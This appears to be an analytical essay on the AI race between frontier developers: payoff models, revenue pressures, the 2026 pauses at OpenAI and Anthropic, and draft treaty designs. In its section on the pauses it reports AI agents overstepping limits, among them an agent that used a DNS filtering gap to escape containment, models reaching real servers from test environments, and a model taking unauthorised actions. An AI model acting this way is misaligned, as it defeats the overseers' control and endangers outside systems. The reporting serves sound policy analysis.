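The calculation assumes that the penalty lapses if everyone races, as it might under a contract between companies. A government could instead fine every developer that races. Then b would fall from 4 to −1, below the payoff of 0 from slowing alone, and slowing would be the better choice even for a developer that trusted nobody. This gives a company that wants to slow a good reason to ask for a law.

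Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, used the same kind of table in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They identified five factors that make cooperation more likely: more confidence in the others (a higher p), a better result when all cooperate (a higher a), smaller losses from cooperating alone (a higher c), smaller gains from exploiting others (a lower d), and a worse result when nobody cooperates (a lower b). These factors affect one another. For example, a company that is open about its intentions can raise its rivals' p, and their greater trust gives it more reason to cooperate.

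They were writing about how much companies invest in safety, and expected those companies to keep competing in research. They asked why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer was that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies pay for their failures. AI companies face weaker versions of these pressures, partly because customers can't easily judge how safe a model is and partly because much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it.

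Askell and her co-authors conceded that their table was crude, because real cooperation comes in degrees and a company may break an agreement without meaning to, or without anyone being able to tell. They also thought that modeling a single round made the problem look worse than it is, since companies that deal with each other repeatedly can reward restraint and retaliate against cheating.

### Formal models of an AI race

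*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known mathematical model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, there is a disaster. For each team, its own success is worth 1, a rival's success is worth 1 − e, and a disaster is worth 0. Here e stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

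Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team gains by changing only its own. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. With two teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, both take full precautions and there is no risk of disaster. Adding a third team lowers everyone's safety to two-thirds, which creates a one-in-three chance of disaster. Halving the enmity removes that risk.

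Information makes the race more dangerous in this example. The two teams took full precautions when they knew neither team's capability. By the model's formulas, they run a 33% risk if each knows only its own capability, and a 42% risk if each knows both. In the last case, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, so a team that is barely ahead takes hardly any precautions. This result is troubling for anyone who wants evaluators to publish how close the companies are.

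Emery-Xu, Park and Trager revised the model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, where the racers are states. They objected that the team with the higher score might not win, since luck plays a part in research. When luck matters a great deal, the race in their model is perfectly safe whatever the racers know. Publishing capabilities is the most dangerous policy only if a small advantage almost settles the result. When a small advantage matters less, publishing capabilities is safer than keeping them private.

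Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the losers of the race contribute to the danger. This fits AI better than the original assumption that only the winner does, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, when OpenAI had not won the race. The change increases the overall risk in the model because each racer bears less of the consequence of its own carelessness. They warn readers not to rely much on any single model, including theirs.

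*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with the Davos meeting at which Hassabis said he would probably favour a pause if everyone joined. Amodei, who was also there, said "I would prefer that", but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In the paper's model, two firms earn more as their own technology advances and less as their rival's does, but progress at the frontier risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, each firm carries on whatever the other does, but when it is high, each wants to stop if and only if the other stops. The Davos remarks fit the high-risk case, so Fudenberg and Koh call the problem one of coordination.

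In a later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can choose any speed and change it at any time, while safety research advances steadily. If the danger is low enough, the firms can't sustain a slower pace. Over a middle range of danger, racing and pacing are both stable, and the firms do better by pacing. In one worked example, the leader slows until its rival catches up and then resumes, while the rival races throughout. The leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it never slows. The loss is only 1.5%, but a firm that maximises profit would still refuse to slow.

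The model also has a range of very high danger in which racing by both firms is no longer stable, because a leader gains by holding back briefly even if its rival doesn't. In the simple table, c is now greater than b. A developer that believed it was in this range would slow down alone out of self-interest. Anthropic's refusal to do so suggests that it either thinks the danger is lower than that or expects its restraint to achieve less than it does in the model.

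Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that divide their computing power between research, customers and safety. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize. In the model, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human scientists. The common rule that suits the labs best would extend this to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so neither percentage is a forecast.

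Gan also calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the danger for labs to accept it. For labs acting together, the required reduction in cumulative hazard (the risk added up over the whole period) is 0.25 percentage points. For a lab that is racing, it is about 8.3 points. Impatience accounts for 0.25 points, the lab's counting only a third of the danger it creates adds 0.5, and the contest for the prize adds the remaining 7.5. But Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research and then fitted the strength of the contest to that assumption. The 7.5 points therefore reflect how strong the rivalry would have to be to explain such a race, and nobody has measured how strong it actually is.

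### Followers may race when leaders slow

A leader considering a slowdown must also consider the developers behind it, whose incentives may differ from its own. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states fear losing control of AI enough, both pause. If they are closely matched and fear it less, both race. Between these cases, the result can be an assurance game, in which each state is willing to pause only if it expects the other to, or a lopsided case, in which the leader prefers to pause but the follower races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

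*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led players to make unsafe choices. In each round of its game, the unsafe choice earned more whatever the other player did: 2.4 instead of 1 if the other was safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the other was unsafe. Over a whole race, two players who were always safe could expect 59 points each, while two who were always unsafe could expect 68 each, multiplied by the chance of avoiding ruin. Mutual safety was therefore better for both once the risk of ruin passed about 13%, but each player still had an incentive to be unsafe in every round.

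In theory, a follower doesn't always race when the leader slows. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that if rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up. A leader far enough ahead of a weak rival can then slow a little without provoking it to race. The leading American companies are too close together to count on that.

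### Revenue, spending commitments and staff

Anthropic would risk losing fast-growing revenue if it slowed down alone. Its annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to roughly $47 billion by late May 2026, according to R&D World. It raised the idea of a pause the following week. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models while it slowed research, but customers could move to a rival as soon as the rival had a better one.

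Anthropic's bills are harder to reduce. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that by November the company had $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments. It expected to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion for computing power outside that total. The commitments alone equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, though they fall due over many years and Anthropic is counting on much higher revenue by then. If it slowed alone, it would still owe the money and might have a weaker model to earn it with, which lowers c. A common slowdown would at least keep customers from leaving for a faster rival, but it could also delay the revenue Anthropic needs. Spending commitments therefore lower a as well, and may make developers reluctant to accept a long slowdown even if everyone else signs.

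Shareholders will add to the pressure. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* puts the company's value at $965 billion in its latest funding round and cites reports that it is seeking a $2 trillion valuation in the share sale, about 31 times July's annualised revenue. Investors who pay that much expect growth. Morningstar's analyst advised them to check whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases, so a delay may well alarm investors even if it reassures the public.

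Mowshowitz finds a more direct conflict in the filing. By his reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to achieve recursive self-improvement, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Amodei wants speed limits on this same activity. If Anthropic alone observed a limit, it would by its own account lose its business, whereas a limit shared by all developers would keep it from losing to a rival that got there first.

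A developer might also worry about losing staff, because a few researchers can make a large difference. Anthropic lists failing to keep key staff among its risks, alongside models that improve too quickly for adequate safety measures (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Competitors offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure pay (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Researchers who want to work on the strongest models might leave a company that slowed. Others might join it because it slowed, given how many employees have asked for a slower pace, and nobody knows which group is larger.

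### The case for a careful leader

Amodei defends Anthropic's speed partly as a matter of survival, but he also argues that a careful company near the front can set off a race to the top. Other companies can adopt the safety methods it publishes. Its good practices attract talented people, so rivals copy those practices to compete for them. Its detailed accounts of the risks help the public oversee all AI companies. He stresses that a race to the top doesn't mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

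Amodei's evidence comes mostly from hiring. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is believable, but he is describing his own company's success and doesn't say how many practices spread. This pressure also works best for practices that a rival can copy without falling behind, such as setting up an evaluator's desk. A six-month delay would be harder to copy because the rival could lose its place in the race.

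Amodei admits a "real tension" in the race to the top. The strategy works better for the leading company, which has more influence over the others, but being ahead also speeds up the field. He adds that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. That weakens the case for staying in front, because a company that slowed a little would keep some of its influence.

Wanting a careful company to lead can also make companies less careful, according to the model in *Racing to the Precipice*. In the model, e measures how much a team minds a rival's success. A company that thinks its rivals are reckless has a high e for admirable reasons, but a higher e still leads it to take fewer precautions. The race therefore becomes more dangerous if several companies each believe that they are the careful one.

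### Is fear of rivals an excuse?

Karpf, who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". He points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares, and that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic. The newsletter Memorandum calls Kaplan's reasoning coherent but says every participant in every arms race has used it to explain why they could not stop.

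Slowing alone may also hurt a developer less than developers suggest. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that being first may bring little advantage in AI, since followers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and in many markets followers do better. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people overestimate the gains from racing and overlook how racing makes opponents race. Anthropic also has some room to slow down. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand and expects the founders to keep control through a special share, so outside shareholders could complain about a delay but probably not prevent it.

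Gan's formulas give a rough estimate of how much a delay would reduce a lab's chance of winning the prize. If three labs are level and one falls a month behind, its chance drops from 33.3% to about 31.7%. After three months it is 29%, and after a year 17%. A short delay therefore lowers the lab's chance only slightly, even though Gan assumed competition strong enough to explain a very fast race. A one-month delay would also reduce the chance of catastrophe by about 0.7 percentage points. A profit-seeking lab is roughly indifferent to this trade, but the public would gladly accept it, because it bears the risk and has no stake in which lab wins.

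One lab can't remove the danger its rivals create. In Gan's model, if one of the three labs eliminated its entire third of the hazard and the other two carried on as before, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 60%, compared with 6% under a common rule. Large restraint by one lab does lead the others to slow in this model, but only part of the way. Amodei also supports laws that would bind Anthropic, which would be surprising if rivals were merely his excuse. Karpf answers that Anthropic is ahead and that the rules it favours tend to give it an advantage.

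The reply shows that unilateral restraint would not be enough, but it does not show that restraint is pointless, because cutting the chance of catastrophe by 15 percentage points would be a very large public benefit. To justify refusing to slow down, a developer has to claim that its rivals would become more dangerous if it fell back, or that it would lose influence it could have used to make them safer. The three labs in Gan's model are identical, so the model cannot be used to test either claim. Both claims seem weak for a delay of a few weeks, since the company would still be selling leading models and publishing its research. They become stronger as the delay approaches a year, when the company might no longer have a model that rivals needed to match.

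## How much have developers slowed without an agreement?

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work in 2026, although no rival had promised to do the same. OpenAI interrupted training twice and shelved a model it had planned to release. Anthropic kept one model from the public in April, and in November it put off training another. Most of these delays lasted days or weeks, while other work continued at both companies.

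### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI first stopped some work right after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It shut off frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or reach the internet, according to its 18 August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Staff then reviewed the workloads one by one and restarted those they judged safe.

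OpenAI had a second reason to hold back on 7 August, when it determined that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. It delayed the release and told the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level while it worked out further protections, and that the company had never before paused any development over safety.

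OpenAI did no reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold on 18 August, while staff trained at a smaller scale and looked for more evidence of alignment. Many Astra workloads were also on hold until security was tightened, but some Astra training already met the new standard and went ahead. Outsiders learned about the two-week pause from OpenAI after it had ended.

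On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was at the Critical level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger safeguards. The release delay that began on 7 August therefore lasted at most 27 days.

OpenAI broadly followed its policy by pausing and adding protections before going further. But it alone judged whether the protections were enough, and it was rewriting the policy at the same time. Around the time of the release, its chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

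The new monitoring may slow OpenAI more than the pause did. It covers all reinforcement learning and testing in which the company's stronger models use tools, and OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing power this work needs. If computing power is the bottleneck, the work now proceeds at five-sixths of its former speed, a loss of about two months per year. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff also have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

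### The September halt and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent was doing an information-retrieval task in a restricted training environment. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, and used it to reach a public chatbot. An alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. The kill switch failed, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

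OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from that day until 1 October, according to the dates in its *Managing frontier AI risk*. It also stopped running them with tools. ChatGPT and the service for outside programmers continued as usual. OpenAI abandoned the training run in which the escape had happened and planned a new one with more alignment work.

The public heard about OpenAI's halt on 25 September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) placed the decision hours after OpenAI's disclosure that day about agents on federal websites. OpenAI later said the halt had begun five days earlier, for a different reason. If a careful news agency could get the date and the reason wrong, a rival company would have had no better way to know whether OpenAI had really stopped.

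The eleven-day pause left OpenAI better able to stop again. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Condon reports that the company expects to "hit pause" again as problems emerge.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because the model, though more persistent at finishing tasks, also did things that nobody had authorised. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont reports. This is the clearest case of a developer giving up a product because of its own tests. The same day, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, so that a run would wait by default until staff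 had made the case for it. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April after the model proved able to find more than ten thousand software vulnerabilities, by the count in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026), but the company was selling newer frontier models by June. The Commerce Department then ordered it to cut off foreign nationals' access to the two most recent models, but a government-imposed interruption is not evidence of a developer's restraint.

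Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs that summer and found three in which its models got out of the test environment and reached real servers. Two of the affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. The newspaper adds that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training in some reinforcement-learning environments. These steps are slightly at odds with the claim that no pause was necessary, although repairing test environments is a smaller matter than stopping work on a model.

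Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced several steps in his second essay on pacing. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists them:

- For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security staff may use it at once.
- Pretraining of the next frontier model will begin in January at the earliest instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks.
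- Anthropic will hold back general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, which detect attempts to use a model for harm, have improved.
- More than 100 technical staff are moving from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, after dozens who had already moved.

Amodei calls these steps experiments and does not promise to keep them permanently. He says no incident led to the pretraining delay, which was meant "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Customers keep the models they already have (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026). Research also continues because the delay applies only to pretraining, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*, 2026).

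### How much time the delays buy

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström could "hardly find words" for how weak he thought the 14-day wait was. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control. A 14-day wait for each generation would give humanity 84 extra days.

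Even 84 days is generous, as he acknowledges, because it assumes that nothing done during the waits helps the next model. In practice, Anthropic's researchers can keep working with the previous model. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimated the effect using the group's forecasting model. If the 14-day rule applied throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The six-week pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay, but it is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues and the new run can use whatever staff discover in the meantime.

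A fixed wait slows a developer more when generations come faster. If a developer needs 120 days to produce a new generation, adding 14 days slows it by about a tenth. If AI systems cut the 120 days to 28, the same wait slows it by a third. However fast the research became, no developer could produce more than 26 generations in a year. All three figures assume that work stops completely during the wait, so they are upper limits. The rule therefore slows Anthropic only a little now and would slow it much more once recursive self-improvement was under way, which is also when the company would be most tempted to end the experiment.

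Amodei has answered part of this criticism in advance. He describes the 14 days as "a first small step" and wants a law to impose a longer wait on everyone. According to Parekh, he also argues that six weeks is a lot when the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Häggström objects that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whether or not its competitors join in. He is among those who want the labs to "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The writer Scott Alexander attacked this position in November, and Mowshowitz and the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin defended it.

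Six weeks can be a long delay compared with Anthropic's lead, which is how Amodei measures it, but Häggström compares it with the time needed to make superintelligence safe, and by that standard it can be very short. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far more than Anthropic could provide by holding back alone.

### The other developers, and what kept moving

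The coverage of the pacing debate mentions no comparable delay at Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI, Meta or Microsoft. Berkowitz says Musk and Hassabis endorsed a slower pace on 12 September but mentions no pause at either man's company. Meta had a reason to consider one, because its models, like Anthropic's, had got out of a test environment, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Any of the four may have held a model back without announcing it, but a rival can't take account of a delay it doesn't know about when deciding whether to slow.

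Meanwhile the models kept improving. OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so by shelving version 6.1 it skipped one release and lost perhaps two months. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was also available by November, before the company announced that it would hold back new general releases.

The underlying research was speeding up as well. On 5 November METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Five days later Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

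A company working at double speed can stop completely for four weeks, work for four more, and make as much progress as it would have made in eight weeks at the old pace. The delays of 2026 were much smaller than complete stops. They may have slowed development compared with what would have happened without them, but they did not make it slower than in 2025.

### What made the companies stop

| What the developer held back | When | What prompted it | What outsiders could see for themselves |
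|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: public release of Mythos Preview | From April | Its skill at finding vulnerabilities | That the public had no access |
| OpenAI: release of Astra | 7 August to 3 September | Evidence of Critical cyber capability | The release, but not the original schedule |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, over by 18 August | The Hugging Face breach and the evidence about Astra | Nothing |
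| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | The Hugging Face breach and the evidence about Astra | Nothing |
| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its strongest models | 20 September to 1 October | An agent's escape during training | Nothing |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved on 28 September | Unauthorised behaviour in the company's own tests | That no release followed |
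| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Announced on 30 November | Misuse classifiers that were not good enough | Whether new models go on sale |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | November to January, at least | No incident, by Amodei's account | Nothing, except to evaluators inside |
| Anthropic: use of new models in capability research | 14 days for each model | No incident; a trial of a rule that Amodei wants in law | Nothing, except to evaluators inside |

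In seven of these nine cases, the developer had already seen something go wrong, or had found a dangerous capability or a weak safeguard. But OpenAI told reporters that its August measures were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although it conceded that the breach showed how urgent they were. Even if the breach played no role, the company's own tests had still given it a warning about Astra.

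Stopping after a warning is better than ignoring it, but it works only if the first warning comes early and does little damage, as the warnings of 2026 did. It also depends on how the company interprets the warning. Axios reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models during cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Yet OpenAI paused its models in August, while Anthropic judged its safeguards sufficient.

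### Are the companies sincere?

On the night of 12 September, hours after Amodei's first essay, David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" or else an election-season "psyop", Berkowitz reports. Technology blogger Rod Trent was also critical, and in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026) he called "frontier" a word that "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat".

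The companies literally did what they were dared to do. Within three weeks OpenAI had halted training and shelved a model. On 30 November Anthropic announced its own limits, and by then the midterm elections were over and could no longer be a motive. A company that only wanted rules to burden its competitors would gain little by burdening itself first. But it could accept a small burden to make its request for rules look better, so the size of the sacrifice matters.

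Amodei writes that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that this is sometimes true, but says that at other times Anthropic doesn't do the right thing, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see. In an earlier post, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he calls it "a frustrating company" for the same reason. OpenAI says that its pause in training and evaluation set it back competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

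Anthropic's share price is a rough measure of what its delay cost. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* imagines a future pause in which the company loses perhaps $2 billion in value a day. When Amodei announced the actual delay, eleven days after Anthropic's stock-market debut, the shares rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85. One morning's trading proves little, and the essay announcing the delay contained other news. Still, investors evidently did not regard six weeks without a pretraining run as a serious loss, so the delay is a weak test of what Anthropic would give up.

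OpenAI may have given up more when it postponed its share listing. Altman said in September that the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Anthropic's listing raised a record $81 billion, which gives some idea of how much money OpenAI was putting off raising. The postponement does not by itself slow the development of any model, and a company can have several reasons to delay a listing. But while the company stays private, OpenAI's managers do not have to explain each pause to public shareholders.

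Pausing also benefited OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, considers the August pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, and told Axios that without it even more of the company's researchers would leave. OpenAI's heads of ethics and of safety systems had recently left. This is some evidence that slowing can help a developer keep staff, at least those who work on safety. The pause could have been sincere even though it also served OpenAI's interests.

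### Does this make the conditional offers more believable?

OpenAI stopped its most important training for eleven days, restarted it and released a stronger model within two months. Fear of rivals is therefore a poor excuse for refusing even a short pause. Nobody has tested whether a developer could do the same with a six-month pause.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it was holding Astra back, and a week later Anthropic said that it had no need to pause. This was consistent with Anthropic's conditional offer of June, since only one rival had slowed, nobody could verify how much, and no developer in another country had joined. But the episode shows that a pause that one company announces in its own words is not enough to make others pause. Anthropic announced its own delay only a few days ago. OpenAI may now face the same choice, but it is too early to judge OpenAI's response.

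*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) reads Anthropic's conduct more pessimistically. It argues that the company is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and will pause only then, to use whatever lead it has for alignment research. It predicts that this lead will be less than a month. If so, the small delays of 2026 are compatible with a plan to go as fast as possible until the end, and even the one longer pause Anthropic intends to take alone would last less than a month.

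OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of good faith than any of the statements in favour of pacing, because the company gave up a product its customers would have bought. Anthropic's pretraining delay is also encouraging, because it is the only time either company has stopped a specific piece of frontier work without an incident or a bad test result prompting it. Both decisions make it somewhat more likely that these two companies would keep to a modest agreement. They are much weaker evidence that the companies would keep to a long one, and no evidence about the companies that have not slowed at all.

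Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in August that pacing means taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes. By her measure, the length of Anthropic's delay matters less than what ends it. Amodei has said he may extend it beyond January. If Anthropic publishes what its staff must achieve before pretraining begins, outsiders will be able to tell whether the delay ended because the safeguards were ready or only because the six weeks had passed.

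## What would make an international framework credible?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each decided alone when to pause and resume work. Under an international framework, they would follow rules that also bound their rivals. Such a framework is credible if its rules, checks and responses to violations give each party reason to expect the others to comply. In June Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism" but gave few specifics, as Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* pointed out. Researchers outside the companies have been more specific, and some have drafted treaties with numbers and deadlines.

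### The parts of a framework

| Part | What it settles | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Which companies and states must take part | A developer outside the deal overtakes those inside it |
| Scope | Which activities the limits cover | Developers move their effort to whatever the limits leave out |
| Trigger | Which event or finding starts the slowdown | Each party waits for a danger that it defines for itself |
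| Checks | How each party learns whether the others comply | Honest parties have to trust rivals who would gain by cheating |
| Graded response | What follows a breach, from a query up to sanctions | Parties must either overlook a small breach or abandon the deal |
| Rule for resuming | What loosens or ends the limits | Some parties refuse to start because they see no end, and others stop complying when it suits them |
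| Exit rule | How a party may leave, and with how much notice | A party leaves overnight and gets a head start |
| A body to run it | Who interprets the rules, sends inspectors and hears disputes | Rivals have to judge one another |

A common trigger matters because companies can respond differently to similar warnings, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer of 2026. With one in place, both would have known in advance whether a model's escape from its test environment required them to stop.

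Improving one part of a framework can weaken another. If more states join, fewer developers remain outside it, but more governments can block a decision. A narrow scope is easier to check, but it leaves developers more ways around the limits.

### Four levels of agreement

Governments need not agree on everything at once. Amodei ranks possible agreements by difficulty, according to an Associated Press account published by ABC News. The most feasible is a ban on "certain narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI", such as producing biological weapons or letting users do so. This requires little trust, because almost every government already wants to keep such weapons from terrorists. A government that broke the ban might gain a weapon, but it would not pull ahead in AI.

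It would be harder to get the United States and its adversaries to test models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body. They would need common tests and testers both sides trusted. Testing before release would also come too late to prevent incidents like the Hugging Face breach.

A speed limit on recursive self-improvement is harder still. Amodei argues that a country could slow from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" without losing much strategic advantage, and that this could make AI much safer. He compares it to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but let each country keep its deterrent.

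The comparison is only partly convincing. A country can deter an attack with far fewer missiles than it could build, so it gives up little by accepting a cap, but nobody knows how much AI capability would be enough to feel safe from a rival. A speed limit also affects leaders and followers differently. Suppose each model generation takes four months and the follower is two generations, or eight months, behind the leader. If both must add a three-month wait to every generation, the follower is still two generations behind but now needs 14 months to reach the leader's present position, so it might reasonably ask for something in return for agreeing.

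The speed limit's waiting period would also have to be longer than Amodei first suggests to slow AI progress much. Lifland estimated that a 60-to-90-day wait for every model improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay AI that matches the best human researchers by about two months. It would delay AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Amodei would let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially.

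The hardest level is full pacing or a pause, in which all the leading developers slow or stop their main work together. A developer that cheated could then take the lead while the others held back, so the framework would need every part in the table. Amodei doesn't want a pause, but other people have written detailed plans for one.

### A treaty to halt the advance

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty article by article. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone. The treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Its limits would apply from the start, without a trigger.

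Members would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ operations. That limit is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, so developers could not repeat training runs they have already done. They could use up to 10²³ operations to further train models that existed before the treaty. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to submit its code and data in advance and use only approved techniques. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. Runs below 10²² operations would need no permission.

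To make these limits enforceable, the treaty would give members 120 days from its entry into force to move every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone hiding a group of chips just below the limit could break the ban only very slowly.

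Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, which is the most controversial part of their scope. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. If that continued for three years, developers could do with 10²⁴ operations what previously took 27 times as many. A limit on computation alone would therefore get weaker every year, even if everyone obeyed it.

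The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other members. Each member could veto decisions. A technical body would handle the daily work and could order a pause in a training run. In an emergency, its director-general could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

A state suspected of a breach would first be asked about it, and would have 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to explain. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, a member with credible evidence that anyone was building superintelligence could sabotage the project or attack it militarily, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. It is hard to believe that the United States or China would keep this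 promise after an attack on its own soil. The more believable threat between those two countries is that if one broke the agreement, the other would start racing again.

Another weakness of the draft is that the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own sites. A member could ask for an inspection of a suspicious site, but the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours only if the whole council agreed. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by giving both countries all the technical body's information and protecting their right to monitor each other by satellite and other remote means. A better rule would let an inspection go ahead unless both countries objected, though it would probably make both more reluctant to sign.

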